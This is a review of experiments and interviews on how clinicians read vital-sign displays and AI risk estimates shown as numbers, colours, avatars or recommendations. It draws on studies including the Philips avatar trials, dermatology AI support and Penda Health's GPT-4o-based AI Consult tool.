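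After three seconds, nearly all the nurses got pulse and oxygen right with either display. The largest gains were in other vital signs, such as temperature and breathing rate. Rössler and colleagues note that ordinary monitors may show these in smaller type or less prominent places. A monitor with larger numbers for these signs might achieve some of the same gain, but the experiment didn't include one.

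The avatar also increased the number of wrong answers, because the nurses left fewer vital signs unanswered. Rössler and colleagues think inexperience is the most likely reason. The increase matters because a nurse who has misread the temperature has no reason to look again, unlike one who knows they missed it.

Bergauer, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload*, tested an intensive care version of the avatar with 25 nurses and 25 doctors. This version also shows devices attached to the patient, such as breathing tubes and lines into blood vessels. After looking at a display for 15 seconds, participants got an average of 14.1 of 22 items right with the avatar and 11.3 with the ordinary monitor.

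Most of this gain came from the devices. For vital signs alone, the number of correct answers rose by only about 10%. Even if all 11.3 correct answers with the ordinary monitor had been vital signs, a 10% increase would account for only 1.1 of the 2.8 extra items. At least 60% of the gain must therefore have come from recognising devices. (The paper says that the rate for devices was 3.32 times higher, but it prints the same figure and confidence interval for participants' confidence, so one of the two is probably a misprint.)

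Participants were more confident with the avatar and found the task less demanding. That extra confidence would be dangerous if the avatar also led to more misreadings, as it did in the nurses' class. We can't tell from Bergauer and colleagues' totals whether this happened, because they counted "no recall" as a wrong answer.

### How much of the gain comes from colour

The avatar differs from a row of numbers in shape, size, movement and position as well as colour, so its results are weak evidence for a plain red, amber or green label. Comparing vital signs that the avatar shows in different ways gives some clues. It shows blood pressure and tidal volume (the amount of air in a breath) by how far part of the body expands. In the intensive care study, participants read both significantly better on the ordinary monitor.

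Köhler, Ebensperger and colleagues (2026), in *Using a Wearable-Based Animated Patient Avatar to Improve Patients’ Perception*, tested a small version of the avatar designed for wearable devices such as smartwatches. The participants were 67 hospital patients, not clinicians. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to the avatar or a conventional display and showed them four invented cases for six seconds each. The median share of correct answers was 67% with the avatar and 46% with the conventional display.

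| Vital sign | How the avatar shows it | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | skin colour | 64% more |
| Temperature | ice crystals or heat waves | 30% more |
| Heart rhythm | regular arrow or lightning flashes | 137% more |
| Heart rate | speed of the arrow in the heart | not significant |
| Breathing rate | speed of the lungs | not significant |
| Blood pressure | thickness of the body | not significant |

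Colour helped with oxygen, but speed and thickness didn't clearly help with anything. The large gain for heart rhythm is weak evidence about doctors, because the comparison group had to interpret a heart trace, which few patients can do. Köhler and colleagues offer another explanation for the oxygen result, which is that skin colour was easy to see even on the small screen, whereas the heart and lungs were small. If so, a large moving shape might work as well as a large coloured one.

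Colour also needs a clear meaning. In an early version of the avatar, low oxygen turned the skin bright blue, and several anaesthesia staff thought the patient was cold, so the designers changed it to purple. On the ADDS chart, stronger colours mark values further from normal, so colour-blind readers can use the depth of the colour as well as the hue.

The developers have a financial interest in the avatar. Philips (2023) announced it as an option on some of its patient monitors in 185 countries. Tscholl, an inventor of the avatar, co-authored all the avatar studies described here. According to the declaration in Köhler and colleagues' paper, Tscholl receives royalties, research funding and fees through development and licensing agreements, and sits on a Philips advisory board. Philips did not fund that study.

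The researchers published unflattering results, such as the tie after ten seconds and the extra wrong answers, which is a good sign. But participants could see which display was the new one, and some had volunteered after an invitation, so they may have been unusually keen on the technology. An experiment by a group with no stake in the product would be more convincing.

### Why a colour may be quicker to read than a number

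A single red dot among grey ones seems to stand out at once, however many grey dots there are. Psychologists call this pre-attentive search, because people notice the odd one out before they attend to each item in turn. Reading digits is slower because it needs sharp vision, which covers only an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. A person looking for one abnormal value among 11 numbers has to read them one after another.

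The avatar's developers tested part of this explanation by tracking the eyes of 30 anaesthesia staff. In Tscholl, Rössler and colleagues (2020), *The Mechanisms Responsible for Improved Information Transfer in Avatar-Based Patient Monitoring*, people had a median of nine vital signs within view during three seconds with the avatar, and four or five with the ordinary monitor. The researchers counted every vital sign within two centimetres of the point where a person was looking. The avatar's body fills much of the screen and shows several vital signs at once, so they counted several from a single look at it. The result confirms that the avatar shows more information in each glance, but not that people take it all in.

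Another experiment, described in the review by Tscholl and colleagues, gives better evidence that people can read the avatar without looking straight at it. Thirty participants kept their eyes on an animated cat while a monitor stood at an angle of 45 degrees. After five seconds, one vital sign became abnormal. Twenty-eight participants identified the change better with the avatar than with numbers.

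Shapes and colours also remain recognisable from further away, because noticing that something is there, or has shifted, takes less sharp vision than telling a 3 from an 8. Milovanovic, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *Avatar-based versus conventional patient monitoring with distant vision*, asked 28 anaesthesia staff to read monitors from 8 and 16 metres. At 16 metres, they recognised a median of 1 or 1.5 vital signs with numbers alone, and 9 or 6.5 when the avatar appeared beside the numbers, depending on the case.

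None of these experiments tested pre-attentive search directly. To do that, researchers would have to add normal readings and see whether people took longer to find the abnormal one. If people detect the coloured reading pre-attentively, their search time should hardly change.

Colour may also reduce how much a reader has to remember. A value of 94 could be a pulse, a blood pressure or an oxygen level, so the reader has to remember both the number and which vital sign it measures. In the ten-second part of the eye-tracking study, participants forgot or confused some of the vital signs they had looked at, more than twice as many with numbers as with the avatar. Readers of the Queensland number chart also had to remember the normal ranges.

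If memory is part of the reason, a distraction should reduce performance less with the avatar than with numbers. In one experiment, 38 participants watched the monitor, sometimes while doing mental arithmetic. They remembered more vital signs with the avatar than with numbers, whether or not they were distracted. But the distraction reduced their performance with both displays, so the avatar doesn't protect a busy clinician from overload.

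The simplest explanation is that the designer has already applied the threshold. Someone who reads a pulse of 104 has to recall that the upper limit is 100 and compare the two numbers, but a dot on a coloured background makes both steps unnecessary. The display also loses detail, as a risk estimate does when it is converted to a colour band. A monitor can show about 300 different pulse values, while the avatar shows three, and the version in the early studies couldn't show trends.

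This loss hardly affected the results, because the researchers asked only for the categories that the colours or the avatar showed, such as "abnormal" or "too high", and never for a value such as "104". Participants would probably have done better with numbers if the researchers had asked which of two fast pulses was faster, or how far a low blood pressure had fallen. The results therefore support colour for a triage nurse who has to decide quickly whether a value is above a fixed limit, but not for a doctor who needs the value itself to choose a dose.

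It is less clear that quicker reading leads to quicker treatment. *User Perceptions of Different Vital Signs Monitor Modalities During High-Fidelity Simulation* summarises an experiment in which 52 teams of anaesthesia staff managed simulated emergencies. Teams performed no worse with the avatar and numbers side by side than with numbers alone, within the margin the researchers allowed. The avatar made teams more likely to name the correct cause of the emergency. University Hospital Zurich uses the same combination in its operating theatres, according to *Pediatric Anesthesia Providers’ Perspective on the Real-Life Implementation*. An anaesthetist there can see from the avatar that blood pressure is low and read the exact value from the number.

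## Experiments on how a risk estimate is shown

A nurse can check a pulse of 104 by feeling the patient's wrist, but nobody at the bedside can check whether the risk of sepsis is 12%. Clinicians therefore have to decide how far to believe a risk estimate, as well as read it. Experiments on risk displays measure up to four outcomes, which researchers often merge under words such as "understanding" or "performance":

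- reading: whether people can report what the screen showed, such as "12%" or "red"
- perceived risk: how likely they then think the event is
- decision quality: whether they choose the right action
- speed: how long they take

A display can do well on some measures and badly on others. Suppose a screen marks a patient with a 12% risk of sepsis in red. A nurse sees the colour, takes it to mean that sepsis is more likely than not, and calls a doctor. If the threshold for calling is 5%, the nurse has read the colour correctly and quickly made the right decision, but believes the risk is more than four times the estimate. This mistake does no harm unless someone relies on it for another decision, such as whether to start antibiotics.

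### Reading numbers and icon arrays against the clock

Designers often show numbers as pictures to make them easier to read. A common choice is the icon array, a grid of 100 symbols in which, for example, 12 coloured symbols stand for a 12% risk. In *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?*, Tiede and Gaissmaier (2023) tested icon arrays on 665 US adults recruited online, not specifically clinicians. They saw how many people out of 100 benefited from each of six invented drugs, and how many had side effects. Participants chose a drug and then answered eight questions about the figures, which stayed on the screen.

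Without a time limit, people took about a third longer to choose a drug with icon arrays than with numbers. They also took more than 50% longer to answer the questions and scored about 9 percentage points lower on them. Other participants had only 15 to 30 seconds for each answer. The limit lowered scores with both formats, but by 15 points more with icon arrays than with numbers, which widened the gap to about 24 points. The format made no significant difference to how often people chose one of the two best drugs, with or without a time limit.

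Six of the eight questions asked for an exact figure or a difference between two figures, which favoured printed numbers. Late answers also counted as wrong, so part of the drop in accuracy came from slowness rather than misreading. The results are evidence against the idea that pictures are always quicker to read than numbers. They are weak evidence about colour bands, because a reader can see that a label is red without counting symbols.

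A third group saw three of the drugs as numbers and three as icon arrays. They chose one of the best drugs less often than people who saw a single format, and they favoured the drugs shown as icon arrays. People who first typed the icon array values as numbers chose about as well as those who saw one format. Clinicians might have similar trouble if one tool showed a percentage and another a colour for the same patient, though Tiede and Gaissmaier did not test that.

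### Higher perceived risk may be less accurate

*Display and perception of risk* (Capan, Schubel and colleagues, 2022) tested sepsis displays with 91 physicians from general medical and surgical wards at 12 US teaching hospitals. The physicians judged patients' risk of dying in hospital. The displays used either text or a figure, and varied in how much information they gave. The fuller version used the PIRO score, which covers the patient's predisposition, the infection, the body's response and organ dysfunction. Schubel, Mosby and colleagues had designed displays for PIRO and for qSOFA, the three-sign score that the Saudi hospitals used, in *Informatics and interaction*.

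Physicians perceived a higher risk of death when they saw the figure and when they had the fuller information. Capan and colleagues treat this as greater awareness of risk, but a higher estimate is an improvement only if the physicians would otherwise have underestimated the risk. If a patient's true risk is 10%, a figure that moves a physician's estimate from 6% to 11% makes it more accurate, but one that moves it from 12% to 25% makes it less accurate.

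The physicians' estimates also varied with how ill the patient was, which is somewhat reassuring, but a display that added ten points to every estimate would preserve those differences and still cause over-triage. To tell whether a display improves physicians' judgement or just makes them more worried about every patient, researchers have to compare the estimates with the death rate among such patients, as they would when checking an AI tool's calibration.

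In *Risky Business* (2019), Schubel, Boxley and colleagues gave 46 nurses and 30 doctors ten cases based on real sepsis patients, with about three minutes to review each. The participants estimated the risk of death from 0 to 100%, then classified it as low, moderate or high. On average, nurses gave higher estimates than doctors. Both groups judged the same patients, so at least one group must have been wrong on average. The researchers did not compare the estimates with the patients' outcomes, so the results don't show whether the nurses, the doctors or both were wrong.

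Nurses also gave higher probabilities than doctors within each category. A nurse and a doctor could therefore both read a red "high risk" label correctly and still have different probabilities in mind. A printed 30% would at least give them the same starting point.

### One probability or seven

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) is an influential early comparison of AI outputs in dermatology. The researchers trained a program to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, some malignant and some benign. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, over half of them certified dermatologists. Each person diagnosed images first without help and then with one type of support.

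| Support shown | Correct diagnoses | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI probability for each of the seven diagnoses | rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI probability that the lesion is malignant | no improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | no improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of earlier human readers who chose each diagnosis | improved | 4.5 seconds |
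| None | no support to compare | 5.6 seconds |

Participants had already studied the image once before they saw the support, so the 4.6 seconds came on top of their first look and do not show that the probabilities made people faster. The comparison with the similar images is more informative, because people spent more than three times as long on those and gained nothing. They opened fewer of the similar images as the test went on.

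The single probability did not help participants because it was in effect a triage output, and the task was diagnosis. Participants had to name one of seven diagnoses, and an 84% chance of malignancy does not distinguish a melanoma from another skin cancer. Tschandl and colleagues note that the single probability might still suit a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

Participants were also more likely to give up their own diagnosis when the program gave another one a much higher probability, a difference that a label alone would not have shown. But they also followed wrong probabilities. When the researchers altered the output to favour a random wrong diagnosis, a median gain of 9.5 percentage points in accuracy became a loss of 6.3 points. Even experts did worse with the altered output.

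The same program performed very differently as a diagnostic tool and as a triage tool. Tschandl and colleagues ran it on photographs that 93 people had taken of their own suspicious lesions. It named the correct diagnosis for only 53.9% of these images, compared with 76.2% of the standard test images. Yet it flagged 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer, at a specificity of 59.2%. The 95.2% is rough because the sample had few cancers and no melanomas. Still, a buyer who looked only at diagnostic accuracy would have rejected a program that might help decide which patients a dermatologist should see.

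Later reviews confirm that AI support can help, but they mainly compare readers with and without it. The review and meta-analysis *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* lists one experiment with a 45-second limit, in which participants classified some images with an algorithm's help and others without it. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* reports that AI raised sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% among generalists but only from 84.2% to 86.3% among expert dermatologists. The generalists' specificity fell by 6.3 points.

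If 20 of every 1,000 lesions were cancerous, generalists with AI would find between five and six more cancers and raise about 62 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra cancer. That ratio seems reasonable if a false alarm leads to a dermatology referral, but high if it leads to major surgery. All of these results come from experiments on selected images.

### A risk estimate with and without advice

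In one of the largest trials of a risk display, anaesthetists in Utrecht tested showing the risk as a number alone. Their model predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery from seven facts about the patient and the operation. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) gives the model's coefficients, from which the risk works out at 77% for a 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, has been sick after surgery before, and is staying overnight after an abdominal operation under inhaled anaesthetic. The risk is about 10% for a 40-year-old man who smokes, has no history of such sickness, and goes home the same day after a minor operation under intravenous anaesthetic.

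The researchers randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated more than 12,000 patients. One group saw each patient's risk of nausea or vomiting on the screen throughout the operation, with no advice on what to do about it. These anaesthetists gave about twice as many preventive treatments as their colleagues, and gave more of them to patients at high risk. But 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting, compared with 43% of their colleagues' patients, a difference that chance could explain.

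The hospital later used the model again, this time with a recommendation beside the number. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compares patients treated after this change with earlier ones who received usual care, with neither the number nor the advice on the screen. It covers 1,483 patients in total. Patients at greater risk got an average of 0.5 more preventive drugs, and the odds of nausea or vomiting fell by 40% (95% confidence interval 17% to 57%). If 40 of every 100 patients would otherwise have been sick, this would reduce the number to about 29. Among high-risk patients, the odds fell by 55%.

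The difference between the two studies suggests that advice works better than a bare number, but nobody randomised the advice. Of the 42 senior anaesthetists in the second study, 34 had taken part in the trial and had since received its results, which may have led them to prescribe more. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge this but still consider the advice a plausible cause, because both prescribing and outcomes changed most where the predicted risk was highest.

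Even if the advice caused the improvement, the way it was displayed may have mattered little. A recommendation adds decision thresholds to the risk estimate by specifying how much the anaesthetist should do at a given risk. A paper guideline with the same thresholds might have worked as well. The second study can't separate the effect of the thresholds from that of showing them beside each patient's risk.

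*Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice* (Kappen, van Loon and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with eight of the anaesthetists, which suggest possible reasons why showing the number alone had so little effect. Those interviewed considered nausea a minor problem and mostly chose drugs by intuition. One doctor who had seen the risks said, "I am not actually calculating the risk." The model also did not weigh the drugs' benefits against their side effects, so the anaesthetists still had to do that themselves. The drugs may also have worked less well in practice than in earlier trials, or the model may have selected patients who responded poorly to them.

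### Advice in a trauma emergency

A trauma team may have minutes to decide on a blood transfusion. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested advice under that kind of time pressure. Thirty-five doctors and other trained providers from six US health systems each worked through 12 cases based on injured children. They had to decide whether each child needed blood and whether the child needed brain surgery. The researchers chose cases in which at least one decision was close.

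A recorded voice described each case for about a minute and a half, and participants had to finish within 30 seconds after it ended. Some cases had no AI support. In others, a display collected the vital signs and injuries as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining cases, the same display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation on each decision after the voice finished. The researchers simulated the AI and deliberately made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

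The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a statistically significant difference. The difference between the two displays was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that adding recommendations to information helps. The recommendation and the risk prediction always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated.

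| Share of final answers that were correct | No AI | Information | Information and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen before the voice finished | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Chosen afterwards | 55% | 65% | 68% |

The first row is a reason to doubt that the recommendations produced most of the gain. Participants chose those answers before seeing any recommendation for that case, when the two AI displays were still identical. Part of the nine-point gap arises because the first row excludes people who later corrected a wrong answer. However, only 16 answers changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared, enough to explain about three of the nine points. The rest could be due to chance, or to people paying closer attention when they expected advice.

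Participants also did about equally well whether the recommendation was right or wrong. This suggests that they didn't follow the advice blindly, but also that it had little influence on their decisions. In 134 of the 408 decisions in this condition, they answered and moved on before the advice appeared.

AI support had no detectable effect on decision times. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and time in choosing when the system should give its advice. In about half of the decisions, participants chose their first answer before hearing the physical examination findings. Advice based on those findings would be better informed but would often come too late. Earlier advice could stop a team from preparing an unnecessary transfusion, but it would be wrong more often.

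Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues that supports showing an AI's recommendation early. Under time pressure, participants answered faster when they saw the recommendation before making their own choice than when they saw it afterwards, with about the same accuracy. However, the participants were not experts, and the AI had all the information from the start, which a system in a trauma room would not.

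### The same estimate as a number or a traffic light

Designers of medical software often assume that colours save clinicians time. *Development of the ADFICE_IT clinical decision support system to assist deprescribing* summarises six articles on how to present risk to physicians and concludes that traffic-light colours are "believed" to speed up physicians' assessment. *Technology Acceptance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Predicting Delirium* reports that the developers of a delirium tool replaced percentages with a bar of three risk categories because clinicians found the percentages unclear.

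We found no experiment that tests the assumption directly by giving clinicians the same AI risk estimate as a number or as a colour and limiting their time. The vital-sign experiments had clinicians and time limits but no AI estimates. The trauma experiment also had AI estimates, but it did not compare a number with a colour.

The nearest comparison comes from customer service. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people, many of them psychology students, to answer ten emails about a Wi-Fi adapter. For each email, a simulated AI ranked eight ready-made replies. One group saw the AI's certainty about each reply as a decimal number, and the other saw it as a traffic light. Markus and colleagues report no time limit.

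Across all ten emails, people shown numbers chose the correct reply 92.5% of the time and people shown traffic lights 91.0%. But the groups differed greatly on the two emails for which the AI ranked the correct reply second.

| AI's top two replies, as numbers | The same replies, as lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
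| 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

On the first of these emails, the red light probably put some people off the correct reply. On the second, both replies were yellow, so people shown colours had to compare the replies themselves, while many of those shown numbers chose the wrong reply because its number was higher. Whether the colours helped or harmed depended on where the cut-offs fell. A hospital could expect the same with two possible diagnoses, or two patients waiting for one bed, whose colours would match or differ depending on the cut-offs.

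Two emails are very little evidence, and Markus and colleagues cannot explain why the group shown numbers also did better on a third email. People who saw the traffic lights rated the task as slightly more demanding, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Inpatient nurses' preferences and decisions with risk information visualization* (2023) describes a simulation in which hospital nurses saw a patient's risk of sudden deterioration in four formats, including a probability, and said what they would do at each point in three cases. AMIA (2024), a professional society for medical informatics, reports that nurses agreed with one another more when they saw the probability. Consistent decisions make a ward's workload easier to predict, but nurses can also agree on a wrong decision, and the study does not settle which format leads to better care.

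## What clinicians say they want, and colour codes in daily use

Interviews can reveal needs and worries that an experiment with fixed questions would miss, though they can't measure how well clinicians read a display. Researchers have asked clinicians which performance figures they want before they use a tool, and how the tool should show one patient's risk.

### Performance figures tied to a decision

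Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly said they knew the usual performance measures but found AUROC hard to use without more context. One clinician could work out what such measures meant each time but couldn't say whether a value was good. Another said a model with an AUROC of 0.88 still isn't good if its balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand.

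Clinicians wanted measures tied to a decision, such as sensitivity and specificity at a relevant threshold, or the number of false positives and false negatives. For tool A in the earlier example, a brochure could replace "AUROC 0.93" with "of 10,000 patients, the tool flags 2,150, of whom 190 have the condition, and misses ten others who have it". Clinicians also wanted to know when a result was "good enough" to base a treatment on, which is a question about the decision threshold.

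Some of the requests would not help much. For example, participants suggested P values because doctors learn about them in training. But in a large enough sample, a tool that is barely better than guessing can have a tiny P value, so it is a poor guide to whether the tool is useful.

Clinicians also asked where the training data came from, how many patients they covered and who was left out. Mingels and colleagues give the example of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in people who have completed treatment. Others used it to help choose a first treatment, but its advice was inadequate for that purpose. Some AI experts wanted the software to refuse to make predictions outside its intended use, but clinicians were divided. One argued that some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests, so a doctor should decide whether the model applies to them.

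The researchers showed everyone three documents about the same model. The first was a model card, a one- or two-page format from Google that records a model's training data, intended uses and performance, mainly for other developers. The second was a Model Facts label, which is meant for clinicians and covers when to use the model and when not to. Its designers borrowed the idea from the fact boxes that explain a drug's benefits and risks to patients. The third followed TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for describing models in journal articles.

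Participants liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most. However, Model Facts lacked the number of patients in the training data, the exclusion criteria and the balance between patient groups, all of which participants found in the TRIPOD-AI document. Mingels and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which users did not understand the performance table in Model Facts. Participants suggested a short summary inside the software, with further layers of detail for anyone who wanted them.

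All eight clinicians worked in specialist centres. Another 18 declined an interview, eight of them for lack of time. Doctors too busy for an interview may also be the least likely to open a second layer of detail. Everyone saw the documents in the same order, which may have affected their preferences.

US rules already require accuracy figures on the label of software that triages scans, but a hospital would still have to calculate the PPV for its own patients. According to Mingels and colleagues, the European AI Act requires professionals to be competent in using high-risk AI systems.

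### Traffic lights in front of the patient

The best-known request for colours comes from *Implementing a QCancer risk tool into general practice consultations* (Chiang, Glance and colleagues, 2015). In consultations with trained actors, fifteen Australian general practitioners (GPs) tried a tool that estimates a patient's risk of several cancers. Many called the percentages "confronting". When a high figure came up suddenly, the GPs felt they had to spend the rest of the consultation reassuring the patient.

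They suggested showing traffic-light colours instead of numbers, or showing advice about tests first, with the numbers available behind it. *Risk prediction tools for cancer in primary care*, a review by Usher-Smith, Emery and colleagues (2015), reports a possible preference for traffic lights with numbers behind them. That would be a sensible design, but it combines two separate suggestions.

The GPs wanted colours mainly because the patient might see the screen. One wanted wording and colours that a doctor would recognise as a strong recommendation but that would not alarm the patient. This preference is about how to talk to worried patients, so it is weak evidence that colours help GPs judge risk. Some GPs valued the numbers for reassuring patients at low risk or persuading reluctant patients to have tests.

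The consultations also showed that GPs entered different symptoms even when actors gave them the same history, a problem that no display can fix. For a woman with bloating, the tool should have given a 1.7% risk of ovarian cancer, but the GPs' entries produced risks from 3.2% to 33.3%. *Evaluating a Clinical Decision Support Tool for Cancer Risk Assessment* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Chima and colleagues, 2025) describes 3% as an international threshold for urgent investigation. If amber began at 3%, the woman should have been green, but every GP who used the tool would have seen amber or red. A GP who saw "33%" might suspect a mistake more readily than one who saw only red.

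Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested software that flagged patients with unexplained weight loss and gave written recommendations on what to do next. They ran 20 simulated consultations with ten GPs. All the GPs found the software acceptable, but half either felt compelled to follow its advice or, when asked, worried about the ethical and legal consequences of ignoring it. One feared being sued for malpractice if they ignored its advice and the patient turned out to have cancer.

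English GPs were less keen on categories alone. For *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, Moriarty, Castleton and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 GPs and 23 people who had experienced depression. Most of the GPs considered broad risk categories vague and thought they should be able to give a figure if a patient asked. Other GPs and some patients thought "low, medium and high" was enough, and one patient said that people "glaze over" when they hear numbers. Another worried that a "red" rating would upset someone who was already anxious. Overall, participants favoured a combination of categories, numbers and pictures, adapted to the patient.

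### What hospital staff ask of alerts and warning scores

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Six of the 14 wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased, five wanted clear graphics with little text, and three asked for colour coding.

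One nurse wanted traffic lights or something similar with a short explanation, and one doctor wanted a confidence interval as well as a score. These requests are compatible, but a single colour can't show a wide interval. If a patient's risk is 18%, with a plausible range of 9% to 31%, the patient could belong in amber or red under the cut-offs used earlier.

One senior doctor would trust the tool to supply "a list of people that I should see" but not to choose a drug or a dose.

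Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, showed prototype displays of a warning score to seven doctors and eight nurses in the US. The participants found the score most useful for triage, and colour useful for marking it as low, medium, high or critical. They also wanted to see whether the score was rising or falling. One doctor would probably pass over a patient with a high but falling score to look at those who were getting worse. A colour based only on the current score would not show this trend.

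Another doctor warned against a new colour scheme. Hospital record systems already use colours and bold type to mark abnormal results, and clinicians have learned to read them quickly. A tool with different rules would require a "cognitive brain switch", which this doctor didn't expect anyone to make under stress. This problem could not have appeared in the experiments on vital signs, because participants saw one display at a time, without a hospital's other software.

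### Why a preference is weak evidence of understanding

People can prefer a display that they read badly. All of Moriarty and colleagues' participants thought pictures of risk were useful, and one GP praised grids of 100 faces. But such icon arrays did worse than numbers in Tiede and Gaissmaier's experiment. Health professionals also liked the combined graph of blood pressure and heart rate, although it was harder to read.

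One likely reason is that clinicians seldom find out when they have misread a display. They can tell whether it looks familiar and feels easy to read, but a nurse who takes "red" to mean a 60% risk when it means 20% may never discover the mistake. One clinician in Butler and colleagues' study suspected that most of their colleagues' views on design were "not based in data or good reason".

The samples are also too small to show what most clinicians want. Three of Rahman and colleagues' 14 participants asked for colour, and even in a random sample that would be compatible with about 5% to 50% of intensive care staff wanting it. The researchers recruited participants through collaborators and recommendations, not at random. They also counted only the people who raised a topic, so a participant who didn't mention colour may still have liked it. The prototype already had red and yellow flags,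 which may have made some people less likely to ask for them.

Interviews are better for finding problems than for measuring how many clinicians share them. A single doctor's warning about clashing colours is enough reason for a hospital to check its own screens.

### Green, yellow and red at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' work during each visit. When an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

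- Green appears as a tick and means that the model found no concerns.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore.
- Red opens a pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The model assigns these colours by following written instructions and examples, whereas the risk bands discussed earlier are based on probabilities. Penda adjusted the instructions and examples by trial and error. For instance, it made missing vital signs red but relaxed the standard for a patient's history after too many red alerts. The designers added the green tick because officers without it kept waiting in case a warning was coming.

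Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The main results start in March, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided, main period |
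|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6%, not significant | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 4%, not significant | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

Some of the gain may reflect record-keeping, because the raters saw only what clinicians had written, and notes were about a fifth longer with the tool by the end of the study. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and some of the researchers worked at OpenAI or Penda.

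Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits where the tool ran many checks. After eight days, 3.8% of the patients reached by phone in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Korom and colleagues also compared the last colour in each visit with the doctors' ratings. For the comparison group, they used colours the software had recorded but not shown to the clinician.

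| Share of visits with an error | Last colour green | Last colour yellow | Last colour red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Choice of tests | 31% | 33% | 29% |
| Diagnosis | 21% | 35% | 46% |
| Treatment | 34% | 54% | 68% |

For diagnosis and treatment, the colours ranked visits in the right order, but a clinician who took a green tick to mean the treatment was correct would have been wrong about a third of the time by the raters' standard. For the choice of tests, the colours were almost useless because errors were about as common after green as after red.

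### Why the study can't credit the colours

AI Consult gave clinicians colours, written advice and pop-ups, any of which could have reduced errors. The clinicians without AI Consult had none of these. To isolate the effect of colour, Penda would have to give two groups the same advice and pop-ups, and show the colours to only one.

The colours alone may not have been enough. In the first month, clinicians could see them, yet 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same as in the comparison group, where nobody saw the warnings. Penda then started coaching clinicians, appointed a champion in each clinic and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it.

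Coaching may not explain all of the improvement either. During the first month, Penda also fixed a fault that had slowed responses, and red alerts became more reliably visible. Both changes could have made clinicians more likely to act on a warning.

Of the 57 clinicians with access to AI Consult, 36 answered a survey, and all 36 said it improved the quality of their care. Michigan Public (2026) quotes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits the tool with helping to catch a heart defect in an infant who "would have just gone home". Such cases can't show how often the tool changes what happens to patients.

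Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this in a later trial at the same clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore can't rule out either a modest benefit or no benefit.

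Experts again rated the records, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, more highly when officers had the tool. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the earlier study may be avoidable.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so these figures are closer to what a hospital could expect if it installed red pop-ups and let clinicians decide how to respond.
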